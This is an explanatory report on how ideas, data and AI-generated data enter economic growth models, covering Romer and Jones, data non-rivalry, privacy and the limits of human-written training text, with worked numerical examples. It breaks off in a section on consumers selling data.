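# Economic growth when AI automates research and is itself made from data and labour

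## How ideas produce growth: the background

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces, usually measured per person. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that US output per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, which doubles income about every 35 years. Economists attribute most of that growth, directly or indirectly, to new ideas.

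Artificial intelligence can help people find ideas, and a research sector makes it from data and human labour. Models of such an economy start from an older theory of how ideas produce growth. The main dispute in that theory, whether a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing for ever, also arises in these models.

### Why machines alone run out

Take an economy with a fixed workforce that saves part of its output and turns it into machines. A production function is the equation that gives output for each combination of inputs. A standard one is

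Y = K^(1/3) × (A L)^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labour and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent on K is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Here 1 percent more machines gives about a third of a percent more output.

If ideas and labour are held at 1, a second unit of machines raises output from 1 to 1.26, a third adds 0.18, and a fourth adds 0.15. Returns diminish because more machines share the same workers, while wear and tear grows in proportion to the number of machines. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year and people invest 20 percent of output, growth stops at 8 units of machines, where output is 2 and the whole investment of 0.4 goes on replacement. If people then double the share they invest to 40 percent, output rises to about 2.8 and stops growing again.

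Robert Solow published this analysis in 1956, and got lasting growth only by letting A rise for reasons outside the model. In the 1980s, some economists instead made output proportional to capital, so that the hundredth machine adds as much as the first. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, calls the rediscovery of this "AK" model a spark for the whole field, because it showed that endless growth requires something that adds to itself in proportion to its own size. Machines are a poor candidate because they need workers to run them.

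### What a non-rival idea changes

An idea, in this literature, is a design, method or piece of knowledge that raises output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on one property of ideas: they are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. A machine is rival. So is a skill such as the ability to add, because the person who has it can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs next to nothing. (Raw data are non-rival too, though they are not yet ideas.)

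Romer's example is a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Suppose the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive. Two factories and 200 workers would then produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs.

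In general, output is F(A, X), where A is ideas and X is all the rival inputs together. Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X), which is called increasing returns.

If the stock of ideas doubles in the economy that had stalled at an output of 2, output jumps to about 3.2 with the same machines. Investment is now 0.63, more than the 0.4 needed for replacement, so machines accumulate again until the economy settles at 16 units of machines and an output of 4. Doubling the stock of ideas has therefore doubled income per person. If ideas keep growing at a constant rate, machines and output eventually grow at that rate too. A state in which all the main quantities grow at constant rates is called a balanced growth path.

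Non-rivalry also means that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas in Solow's economy it depends on machines per person. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. The total stock of ideas is easy to increase by adding researchers.

### Who pays for research

The same property makes ideas hard to pay for. If competition drives the price of a disk drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue covers the factory and the wages but not the 10,000 hours of design. Earlier theories avoided this problem by treating technology as a free public good or as an accidental by-product of other activity. Romer wanted to model firms that do research deliberately, for profit, so he had to give them some market power. A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning its owner can stop others from using it, and patent law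 makes designs excludable.

In Romer's model, a research sector produces designs using skilled people and the existing stock of ideas. A manufacturer buys the patent on one design and makes a new kind of capital good from it. Firms that produce final goods rent these capital goods and combine them with labour. Because nobody else may make the same good, the manufacturer can charge more than its production costs. Would-be manufacturers bid the price of each patent up to the present value of its future profits. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a design that will earn $1 million a year in profit forever sells for $20 million, and this money pays the researchers. A higher interest rate lowers the price of designs and draws people out of research, so growth slows.

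In this model, A is the number of designs, each for a new variety of capital good. Later models in which data help to create varieties use the same approach.

The patent covers only the making of the good. Another inventor can read the patent application for a widget and use it to design what Romer calls a "wodget", without paying anyone. In Romer's model, the market produces too little research partly because nobody pays researchers for the help they give to later researchers. The markup is another reason, because the owner of a design collects only a fraction of what the design adds to output.

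### The ideas production function

The theory still needs an equation for how many new ideas a given research effort yields. The usual form of this ideas production function is

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. L is now the labour employed in research, and θ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers making the same discoveries. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ = 0.75.

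The exponent φ (phi) measures the returns to past ideas, and most of the disagreement is about its size. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, as calculus and the microscope did. If it is zero, a researcher finds the same number of ideas a year however much is already known. If it is below zero, new ideas get harder to find as discoveries accumulate, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

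What matters for living standards is the growth rate of ideas, g, so divide both sides by A:

g = θ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Let the research workforce grow at a rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. For g to stay constant the two must grow equally fast, so λn = (1−φ)g, and therefore

g = λn / (1−φ)

With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and a research workforce growing by 1 percent a year, ideas and output per person both grow by 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 percent a year.

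Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. Suppose the research workforce doubles overnight and then keeps growing by 1 percent a year. Growth jumps to 4 percent. But at that rate the bottom of the fraction rises by 2 percent a year and the top by only 1, so growth gradually falls back to 2 percent. The stock of ideas ends up four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces growth, but the growth lasts only as long as research inputs keep increasing. A one-off increase in research raises the level of income but raises its growth rate only temporarily.

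By a formula in Jones's 2022 review, growth in this example takes about 40 years to fall halfway back toward its long-run rate, reaching 3 percent. Someone living through those decades would find it hard to tell whether the boost was temporary or permanent.

Now set φ = 1. The bottom of the fraction becomes A^0, which is 1, and what remains is g = θ L^λ. A fixed research workforce sustains growth for ever, and a larger one sustains faster growth for ever. This is fully endogenous growth, and it is the case that Romer chose, with λ = 1 as well. If one million researchers give 2 percent growth, two million give 4 percent, and there is no drift back. A research workforce that keeps growing no longer gives a balanced growth path at all. At 1 percent a year it pushes the growth rate itself up from 2 percent to 4 percent after 70 years, and to 8 percent after 140. (With φ above 1, growth accelerates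 even when the workforce is fixed, a case that returns in models of automated research.)

Romer acknowledged that his result depends on this choice, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the choice on the grounds that recent history showed no sign of research opportunities running out, and that it made the algebra easier. In his 2019 essay on Romer, Jones also objects on theoretical grounds that non-rivalry is no longer essential when φ = 1. The economy still grows for ever even if knowledge is treated as rival, like another kind of machine. The assumption therefore hides the importance of non-rivalry, which was the new idea in Romer's paper.

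### The evidence on φ

The bigger problem with φ = 1 is empirical, because it implies that a permanent increase in research should permanently raise growth. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that data from industrial countries contradict this. A companion paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, also Jones (1995), contrasted the rapid exponential growth in the number of scientists and engineers with growth rates that showed no trend. Even the share of US workers employed in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993 (Jones 2002). Romer's equation implies that US growth should have at least tripled over those years, but nothing like that happened. Jones therefore let φ fall below 1, which gives the semi-endogenous formula above.

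Defenders of fully endogenous growth reasonably answered that a bigger economy has more products, so its extra researchers may spread out across them. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, research per product is unchanged, and there is no reason for growth to change either. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* presented an early model of this kind. On this view, φ could still be 1 within each product line, and national totals could not rule this out.

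Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore looked at single products and industries. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which should be constant if φ = 1 and λ = 1. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

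In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar pace for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied. For the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. At that rate, it halves about every 14 years.

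The whole-economy figures are rougher than the chip figures. They measure research effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the wage of highly educated workers, and they leave out research done abroad. They measure the output of ideas by total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not account for, which can also change for reasons unrelated to research. But these errors would have to be enormous to cancel a 41-fold fall in research productivity. The case studies also largely rule out the explanation that research is just spread across more product lines, because they show the decline within product lines, where models like Young's require research productivity to stay constant.

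"Harder to find" has a narrow meaning here. It refers to percentage improvements, so it holds for every φ below 1, including the φ = 0.5 of the worked example, in which each researcher finds more new ideas every year in absolute terms. How much harder varies a great deal. One can estimate 1−φ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips that is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. Estimates reported in Jones's two reviews, with the growth that each would imply if the research workforce grew by 1 percent a year and λ = 1, are:

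| | 1−φ | φ | Implied long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% a year |
| Firm-level data | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| US economy | 3 | −2 | 0.33% |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | −5 to −6 | about 0.15% |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for crops because chips improved so much more. Each doubling made the next only a little harder, but there were a great many doublings.

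In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones treats φ ≈ −2 as a rough fit that assumes λ = 1; more duplication would imply a higher φ. These parameters affect long-run growth only through the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is easier to estimate. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) divides US productivity growth of 1.61 percent a year by research growth of 4.2 percent a year to get 0.38. A research workforce growing by 1 percent a year would therefore sustain growth of about 0.4 percent a year, a fifth of the usual US rate.

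The United States has managed 2 percent growth, but Jones's accounting attributes only about 20 percent of growth since 1950 to population. The rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue forever. The share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent, for example, and 20 years of schooling makes a researcher better by a fixed amount. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, concludes that long-run growth depends on how fast the worldwide number of people searching for ideas grows. The worldwide number matters because ideas cross borders, so a small country such as Luxembourg can use discoveries made elsewhere.

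### When one input can replace another

If the supply of researchers determines the pace of growth, it matters whether anything else can do their work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, then σ is 0.5. It is zero for left and right shoes and close to infinite for petrol from two neighbouring stations. The production function at the start of this section is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has a σ of exactly 1.

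When only one input grows, output has a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if σ is 1 or more. Suppose a laboratory uses software and researchers with equal weight, and both inputs and its output start at 1. If σ is 1, ten times as much software raises output to 3.2, and a hundred times as much raises it to 10. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much software raises output to only 1.8, and no amount can raise it past 2, because the fixed number of researchers limits it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call production with σ below 1 a "weak link" process, since the input that is scarce and hard to improve limits total output however fast the others grow.

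## Raw data, processed data and ideas

Software that learns needs data as well as researchers. Data is like ideas in that any number of people can use it at once, but the two enter the growth equations in different places, and an economy gets them in different ways.

Suppose a company runs a fleet of cars with cameras. The cars record footage and sensor readings as they drive. Staff throw out the faulty footage and mark the pedestrians and traffic lights in the rest. A computer then uses the marked footage to adjust a program until it predicts what an expert driver would do. Finally, the engineers publish a paper explaining how they trained the program. The company now has four different things:

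| | What it is | Where it comes from | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage and sensor readings | Raw data | Cars record it as they drive | D |
| Footage with pedestrians and lights marked | Processed data | Staff and software clean and label raw data | D, with labour added |
| Trained driving model | AI technology | Computers fit a program to the processed data | M |
| Published training method | Idea | Engineers work it out | A |

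Anyone can store all four as strings of ones and zeros and copy them for next to nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2020) built a model of the economy around this property in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, and several later models of data and growth borrow from theirs. In the working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019) define an idea as a set of instructions for making something, and data as all other information, such as medical records or a million labelled photographs. Data may still help someone to make things.

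By this definition, the trained driving model is an idea, because it is a set of instructions for turning sensor readings into steering. Economic models with a separate AI sector still give trained AI models their own symbol, M, to track what that sector produces. Whether something is data or an idea also depends on who uses it. A patent application is an idea to an engineer who learns from it how to build a widget, but it is data to a company that trains a language model on its text.

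### What more data does to output

Jones and Tonetti write the output of one variety of good as

Y_i = D_i^η × L_i

where L_i is the labour that makes variety i and D_i is the data its producer can use. With a little driving data, a car can learn to brake in an emergency. With more, it can cope with motorways and heavy traffic. Data in this model improve the quality of an idea that already exists, here the design of a self-driving car, whereas a new idea adds a new variety.

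The exponent η (eta) measures how important data are, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06. Doubling labour doubles output, while doubling data raises it by about 4 percent. Doubling both multiplies output by 2.08, so returns to scale are slightly increasing. A firm would need about 100,000 times as much data to double output through data alone.

The value of 0.06 rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a casual guess, that data account for no more than 5 percent of national income. They also looked at image-recognition programs trained on up to 300 million pictures. On average, doubling the number of pictures cut the error rate by 5 to 6 percent, and the largest study showed no sign of the curve flattening. These results support the shape of the equation more than the value of 0.06, because nobody knows how lower error rates translate into productivity. For example, halving a driving program's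 errors might be worth little if a person still has to sit behind the wheel, but a great deal if the car no longer needs a driver.

Economists also disagree about whether the benefit of data has a limit. *Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp and Chung, 2024), a review of the field, describes a rival model by Farboodi and Veldkamp in which firms use data only to forecast, for example whether customers will want blue or purple shoes. The benefit is limited in this model because forecast error cannot fall below zero. Suppose that quality is 10 minus the variance of the forecast error, and that each doubling of data halves the variance, from 4 to 2 to 1. Quality then rises from 6 to 8 to 9 and never passes 10, whereas D^0.06 has no upper limit.

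Which equation fits probably depends on how people use the predictions. Veldkamp and Chung point out that scientists in drug research can use predictions to decide which directions are worth pursuing. Data that only improve a prediction can therefore still help produce new ideas, which do not run into the same ceiling.

### Sharing across firms, across sectors and over time

Economists who call data non-rival may mean that many firms can use the same data, that the same data can be used in both production and research, or that people can keep benefiting from the data later. Models differ in which of these claims they rely on.

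Jones and Tonetti are concerned with firms. If Waymo trains its cars on Tesla's records, Tesla has as many records as before. When firms share data broadly, long-run growth in income per person is

g = (1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)) × n

where n is population growth and σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods. The term 1/(σ−1) is the gain from a growing number of varieties, which the next section explains. The term η/(1−η) is the gain from shared data. It is slightly larger than η because extra output generates extra data. If firms may use only their own data, this term disappears. With σ = 4, η = 0.06 and a population growing by 2 percent a year, growth is 0.79 percent with sharing and 0.67 percent without.

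Whether sharing data speeds up growth depends on how widely firms share it. If each firm passes its data to ten others, every firm has more data, but the amount per firm does not rise as the economy adds firms, so income is higher but growth is unchanged. If each firm passes its data to a quarter of all firms, the amount of data each firm can learn from rises with the size of the economy, and growth is faster.

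The effect on the level of income is larger. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, a ban on selling data cuts consumption per person to about half its level under the best possible degree of sharing. The example has about 100,000 firms, so sharing gives each firm something like 100,000 times as much data, which is roughly enough to double output.

This is surely too generous for a whole economy, because it assumes that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. Footage of traffic, for example, is of little use to a bakery. Jones and Tonetti accept that the model fits a single industry better, such as radiology or self-driving cars. They also cite a study by Bajari and colleagues, which found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on it, but hardly improved with more products in the same category. Most of the gain from sharing data therefore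 probably comes from firms doing the same task, although language models may be an exception because they train on text of every kind.

*Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (Cong, Wei and colleagues, 2021) models data sharing across sectors by putting the same D into two equations, one for producing existing goods and one for inventing new varieties. An economy with 100 workers that employs 80 in production has only 20 left for research, but if it has 100 units of data, both sectors can use all 100.

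Using data in production affects privacy differently from using it in research. Each time a manufacturer uses a driver's records, the driver again risks a leak. A brake design that researchers based on those records reveals nothing about the driver, so manufacturers can use it indefinitely without further risk to privacy. Cong, Wei and colleagues call this "desensitizing" the data, and give it as one reason for concluding that research contributes more to data-driven growth than production does.

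In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021) assume that data become worthless at the end of each period, but the varieties that researchers created with the data remain and help later inventors. They call this dynamic non-rivalry, a slightly misleading name, since the idea lasts rather than the data. The company in the example could delete its old footage and keep the brake design. Data can also be non-rival over time in a more literal sense, because training a model on footage does not wear the footage out. An extension of their model drops the assumption that old data are worthless.

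### Data that lose their value, and data that firms keep secret

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's commentary *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Some kinds of data do fit the definition poorly.

Investors buy satellite pictures of traffic near shops to estimate a retailer's sales before the retailer announces them. The only investor with the pictures can make money, but if a hundred have them, the share price moves at once and nobody gains much, even though the pictures are no less accurate. Veldkamp and Chung make the general point that the value of data depends on how intensively others use them, just as the value of making widgets depends on how many other firms make widgets. The pictures are still non-rival, because one investor's use of them doesn't prevent another's, even if it reduces the other's profit.

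A second user of the same data contributes to growth, however, only by adding to total output. A second carmaker with the driving records can also make safer cars, whereas a second investor with the same pictures mostly takes profit from the first. In a 2020 presentation of their model, Jones and Tonetti limit it to data that improve a product and exclude data that help someone make a better-informed decision. Applying their finding of increasing returns to data that inform decisions would therefore need a separate argument.

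Other data lose their value with age. Veldkamp and Chung measure what a firm knows by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its forecast error. If nothing new comes in, a variance of v grows by the next period to

ρ²v + s²

where ρ (rho) measures how much of today's situation carries over and s² is the variance of new changes. Suppose v is 0.1, so precision is 10. Mailing addresses change slowly. With ρ = 1 and s² = 0.01, precision falls only to 9.1. Fashions change quickly, and with ρ = 0.5 and s² = 0.75 it falls to 1.3.

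Ageing does not make data rival either, because data age at the same rate whether one firm uses them or a thousand. But a firm that relies on fast-ageing data must keep collecting more just to know as much as it did last year. Driving footage contains information that ages at different rates, since road layouts change much faster than the way pedestrians move. The models of Jones and Tonetti and of Cong, Xie and Zhang assume that all data last for one period, which avoids this complication but makes the models unsuitable for valuing an accumulated stock of data.

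Secrecy is a simpler matter. Encryption makes driving records excludable, as a patent does a design, but they remain non-rival. Secrecy does prevent the economy from getting the full benefit, and firms have good reason to choose it. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a firm that sells all its data has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its market to a competitor, which means it would last five years on average. (Whether consumers should own the data instead is a question for the section on markets.)

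### How data differ from ideas, patents and experience

Ideas are harder to keep secret than data. Veldkamp and Chung give the example of garment workers in Bangladesh who used what they had learned to start their own firms. Engineers in Silicon Valley likewise take their knowledge to their next employer. But no employee can memorise a million hours of footage, so anyone who wants to take it has to copy the files, which is a crime.

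Learning by doing differs from data for the same reason. Veldkamp and Chung define it as coming to understand a process by engaging with it, so the knowledge is in the worker's mind. A test driver who has learned to handle ice takes that skill to another job but leaves the recordings of the test drives behind.

No system comparable to patents gives the owner of a data set an exclusive right to use it, although trade secret law offers some protection. Veldkamp and Chung suggest that such a system may be unnecessary for data, because buying and selling produce data anyway.

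Data are also easier to sell. A seller can tell a buyer how many trips a data set covers, and in which cities, without revealing what the data show. A buyer who cannot afford 1,000 records can buy 999. A firm can also keep the data and sell a service based on them, such as showing an advertisement to a certain type of user.

When ideas leak, later inventors get help without paying for it, which is one reason why φ, the returns to past ideas, can be above zero. Data provide much less of this help. Akcigit and Ates found that US business dynamism has declined mainly because knowledge now spreads less from the largest firms to the smallest. Veldkamp and Chung speculate that the shift from ideas to data could explain part of this decline. The timing fits, but Akcigit and Ates measured the spread of knowledge in general and did not show that data are responsible.

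### Data that people make on purpose

The argument that data need no patents holds only when data are a by-product. Some data take labour to make, just as a design does. Waymo set up artificial towns and drove test cars around them to generate records, and AI companies pay people to label images and write example answers.

If competitors can freely copy a set of labelled images, the company that paid for the labels, like the designer of Romer's disk drive, cannot recover its costs. A company that pays for data therefore needs secrecy or some other source of market power, but one that merely collects data may not.

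By-product data need labour as well before anyone can use them. Veldkamp and Chung describe a model by Abis and Veldkamp in which analysts turn structured data into knowledge:

knowledge = B × D^α × L^(1−α)

Here L is the number of analysts and B is how productive their methods are. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the data with the same number of analysts only doubles the knowledge. Abis and Veldkamp used hiring and wage data to estimate α separately for older methods and for machine learning. The two estimates differed so much that Abis and Veldkamp compare the change to the industrial revolution.

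Growth models that treat D as a free by-product therefore describe the raw footage well but the labelled footage poorly. Raw data can accumulate without labour, whereas the supply of processed data also depends on how many people or programs are available to process it.

### Whether human-written text is running out

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes, and the supply of that text is limited. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for differences in quality and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The paper projects that developers will be using the whole stock at some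 point between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train models on far more text than is efficient for the models' size.

Later papers mostly repeat such estimates. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) puts the stock at about 400 trillion tokens and reports a forecast that public text will run out by 2028, or by 2026 if developers reuse data heavily. It also reports that training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, probably holds more than 100 trillion.

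As a rough check, a training set of 20 trillion tokens in January 2026 that grows 2.4-fold each year reaches 300 trillion in about three years, in early 2029. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, it takes just under two years, and if it is 1,000 trillion, about four and a half. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore moves the date by less than three years, because demand grows fast. New text makes little difference because Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month to more than 300 billion, or at most 20 percent a year, while demand grows by 140 percent.

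The date would be earlier if the leading developers already use much larger datasets than the published ones. It would matter less if they can train on private text, or on video and sound, which the estimate leaves out.

"Running out" of text means that developers can no longer make each training set much larger than the last by adding unused text. After that, human-written data can grow only as fast as people write more. Training does not use text up the way burning uses up oil, so the next model can still learn from all of it again.

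### Data made by AI

Developers can also use AI systems to produce training data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* cites evidence that varied AI-generated data improve language models, but it describes two dangers. Models trained repeatedly on their own output drift away from the original data, which researchers call model collapse. AI-generated text also lacks the variety of human language.

Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, turned this trade-off into a growth model. Firms combine two kinds of data. Producer data, D_P, are records of real production, and workers have to collect and clean them. AI-generated data, D_A, are cheaper because the existing stock helps to produce more. The quality of the mixture is

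Q = (D_P / D_A)^τ

and the probability of an error is

e = e₀ × exp(−ξQ)

When an error occurs, the firm produces nothing in that period. Chang and colleagues set τ (tau) at 0.5, ξ (xi) at 1 and e₀ at 0.95. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, Q is 1 and the error rate is 35 percent. The error rate rises to 58 percent when there is four times as much AI-generated data as producer data, and falls to 13 percent when there is four times as much producer data as AI-generated data.

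Adding AI-generated data also raises output by increasing the total amount of data, as in Jones and Tonetti's equation, but the gain is small when η is 0.06. If a firm starts with equal amounts of AI-generated and other data and then quadruples the AI-generated data, the larger data set raises output by about 6 percent, while the share of output not lost to errors falls from 65 to 42 percent. Expected output therefore falls by about 31 percent.

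In the long run, the result depends on which kind of data grows faster. The stock of AI-generated data follows

dD_A/dt = ψ × D_A^ζ × L_A − δ × D_A

where L_A is the labour in the AI sector, δ is the rate at which the data lose their value and ψ is a constant. The exponent ζ (zeta) plays the same part as φ in the ideas production function, so the long-run growth rate is n/(1−ζ). With a population growing by 2 percent a year and ζ = 0.25, AI-generated data grow by 2.7 percent a year. Chang and colleagues chose their other numbers so that producer data grow equally fast, which keeps the error rate constant. Output per person then grows by 0.83 percent a year.

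If ζ is 0.5, AI-generated data grow by 4 percent a year and outpace producer data. Quality falls towards zero and the error rate rises towards its ceiling of 95 percent. Yet output per person grows slightly faster than before, at 0.91 percent, because once the error rate stops rising, it lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. It is hard to believe that growth would speed up in an economy where 19 out of 20 products fail. Managers would presumably stop using the data long before then.

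In the model, firms use less producer data than would be best for the economy because they do not take full account of how their choices affect data quality. Chang and colleagues therefore favour rules or subsidies that make firms use more real-world data. They also find that it would be best to have only one company generating AI data, whereas competition produces several. This result follows largely from their assumption that each company builds only on its own stock of data, so dividing the industry among several companies loses the benefits of sharing data.

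Chang and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration, and some are little more than placeholders. The most important is ζ, because it determines which kind of data dominates in the long run. They set it at 0.25 after asking ChatGPT how much existing data it uses to generate new content and taking the lowest answer. They chose the basic error rate of 95 percent themselves.

They also assume that AI cannot generate new information about the real world. This is reasonable for text that nobody checks, but less so when a program can test each result, as with computer code or a mathematical proof, because developers can then discard the errors before they train on the rest.

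## New product varieties from data and research labour

Data may do more for growth by helping researchers invent new products than by improving existing ones. Most models with this result build on Romer's idea that research adds new varieties of goods. They differ on whether such growth can continue without a growing population, and on how much data people will keep supplying as they get richer.

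### Why more varieties raise output

Suppose a workshop buys eight machines, and x machines of one kind contribute x^(1/3) units of output. Eight drills contribute 2 units in total, of which the eighth drill adds less than 0.1 units. One machine of each of eight kinds contributes 8 units in total. The eighth drill adds little because the other seven leave it little to do, while a first lathe adds more because it can do work that no drill can.

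For a whole economy with L workers, N varieties and K machines spread evenly over them, each variety has K/N machines, and output is

Y = L^(2/3) × N × (K/N)^(1/3) = K^(1/3) × (N L)^(2/3)

This is the production function from the start of the report with N in place of A, so new varieties offset the diminishing returns to machines just as new ideas do. In a textbook chapter on product variety, Aghion and Howitt show that once firms have chosen how many machines of each kind to use, both output and GDP are proportional to N.

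In other models, varieties are consumer goods with an elasticity of substitution σ. Spreading the same labour over N varieties then multiplies the value of output by N^(1/(σ−1)). Doubling the number of varieties raises that value by 26 percent if σ is 4, but by only 8 percent if σ is 10, because the goods are then closer substitutes. This explains the term 1/(σ−1) in Jones and Tonetti's growth formula. Each new variety in their model takes a fixed amount of labour to create, so the number of varieties grows at the population growth rate, n, which adds n/(σ−1) to the growth rate of income per person.

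Both versions assume that a new variety leaves the old ones as useful as before. A lathe does not make a drill obsolete, but streaming put most video rental shops out of business. Counting such replacements as additional varieties would overstate growth.

### What an inventor earns

In the model of Cong, Xie and Zhang, as in Romer's, whoever invents a machine gets a monopoly on making it. Suppose 90 workers make final goods, and each machine costs 1/9 of a unit of output to make and lasts for one period. A 1 percent rise in the rental price reduces rentals by about 1.5 percent. The inventor's most profitable price is three times the production cost, at which firms rent 90 machines and the inventor makes a profit of 20. At twice the cost, firms rent 165 machines and the profit is 18.4. At four times the cost, they rent 58 machines and the profit is 19.5.

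At that price the new machine adds 90 units to output. Making the machines uses 10 units, which leaves a net gain of 80. The inventor keeps 20, and the workers get the other 60 through higher wages.

The profit from a machine's design depends on how many workers use the machine, and other varieties do not reduce it. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, so does the profit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a design that earns $1 million in its first year is then worth $25 million, compared with $20 million if the profit stayed constant.

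Research can also fail. *Trade, Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) models each unit of research spending as having only a chance of success, with firms entering research until the value of a variety equals the expected cost of inventing one. If each $1 million of research has a 4 percent chance of producing a variety, the expected cost is $25 million, so firms keep entering until a variety is worth $25 million.

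### Adding data to the research equation

Jones and Tonetti use data only to improve existing goods. Cong, Xie and Zhang use data only in research, where firms combine them with labour to invent varieties. A bakery that collects no data can still benefit, by buying an oven that engineers designed with data. The equation extends the ideas production function:

dN/dt = θ N^φ D^ξ L^(1−ξ)

Here L is research labour, including the people who do the computing, and D is the data that all consumers supply in the period. The exponent ξ (xi), between 0 and 1, is the weight of data in research. As before, θ is the productivity of research and φ is the returns to past ideas, which here are past varieties.

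The long-run growth rate follows in the same way as for ideas: growth is constant when D^ξ L^(1−ξ) grows as fast as N^(1−φ). If data grow at a rate g_D, research labour at n and varieties at g, then ξ g_D + (1−ξ) n = (1−φ) g, and so

g = [ξ g_D + (1−ξ) n] / (1−φ)

Output per person grows at the same rate, because output is proportional to N.

With φ = ξ = 0.5 and n = 1 percent, g is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5, or 2 percent, if data also grow by 1 percent a year. If data stop growing, only the labour term is left and g is 0.5/0.5, or 1 percent. If data grow by 3 percent a year, g is 4 percent.

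Growth again moves slowly from one rate to another. If data stop growing in an economy that has been growing by 2 percent a year, growth is still about 1.8 percent after 20 years and takes about 80 years to reach 1.5 percent, halfway to its new rate.

The weight ξ matters only if data and labour grow at different rates. When both grow by 1 percent, growth is 2 percent whatever ξ is. Relying more on data in research therefore raises long-run growth only if the supply of data grows faster than the supply of researchers.

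The formula also allows growth with a fixed number of researchers. If n is zero and data grows by 1 percent a year, g is 1 percent. But this takes the growth of data as given, and the data that people generate may not keep growing if the population does not.

The equation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between data and researchers is exactly 1. If it is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the growth rate. If data grew by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, long-run growth would then be 2 percent rather than 4. Cong, Xie and Zhang do not test this assumption, which matters most in the optimistic cases, where data grow much faster than the research workforce.

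### Why people supply less data as they get richer

In this model, consumers generate data when they buy things. They own the data and can sell them to research firms, but selling exposes them to leaks and misuse. If c is a person's consumption and d the data that person sells, well-being in each period is

(c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ) − d^ω

The first term is the benefit of consumption and the second is the cost to privacy. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if γ is 1 and falls by a factor of 5.7 if γ is 2.5. The exponent ω (omega) measures how steeply the privacy cost rises with the amount of data sold.

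People sell data until the privacy cost of one more record equals the value of the money they get for it. Suppose γ is 2.5, ω is 1.5 and incomes rise by 1 percent. Payments for data are a constant share of income in the long run, so they rise by 1 percent too. But each dollar is now worth 2.5 percent less to its owner, so the payments as a whole are worth about 1.5 percent less. People therefore accept 1.5 percent less privacy cost, and with ω at 1.5 that means selling 1 percent less data. In general, data per person grow at the rate

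g_d = −(γ−1) g / ω

which is negative whenever γ is above 1. Cong, Xie and Zhang cite a range of studies that put γ above 1.

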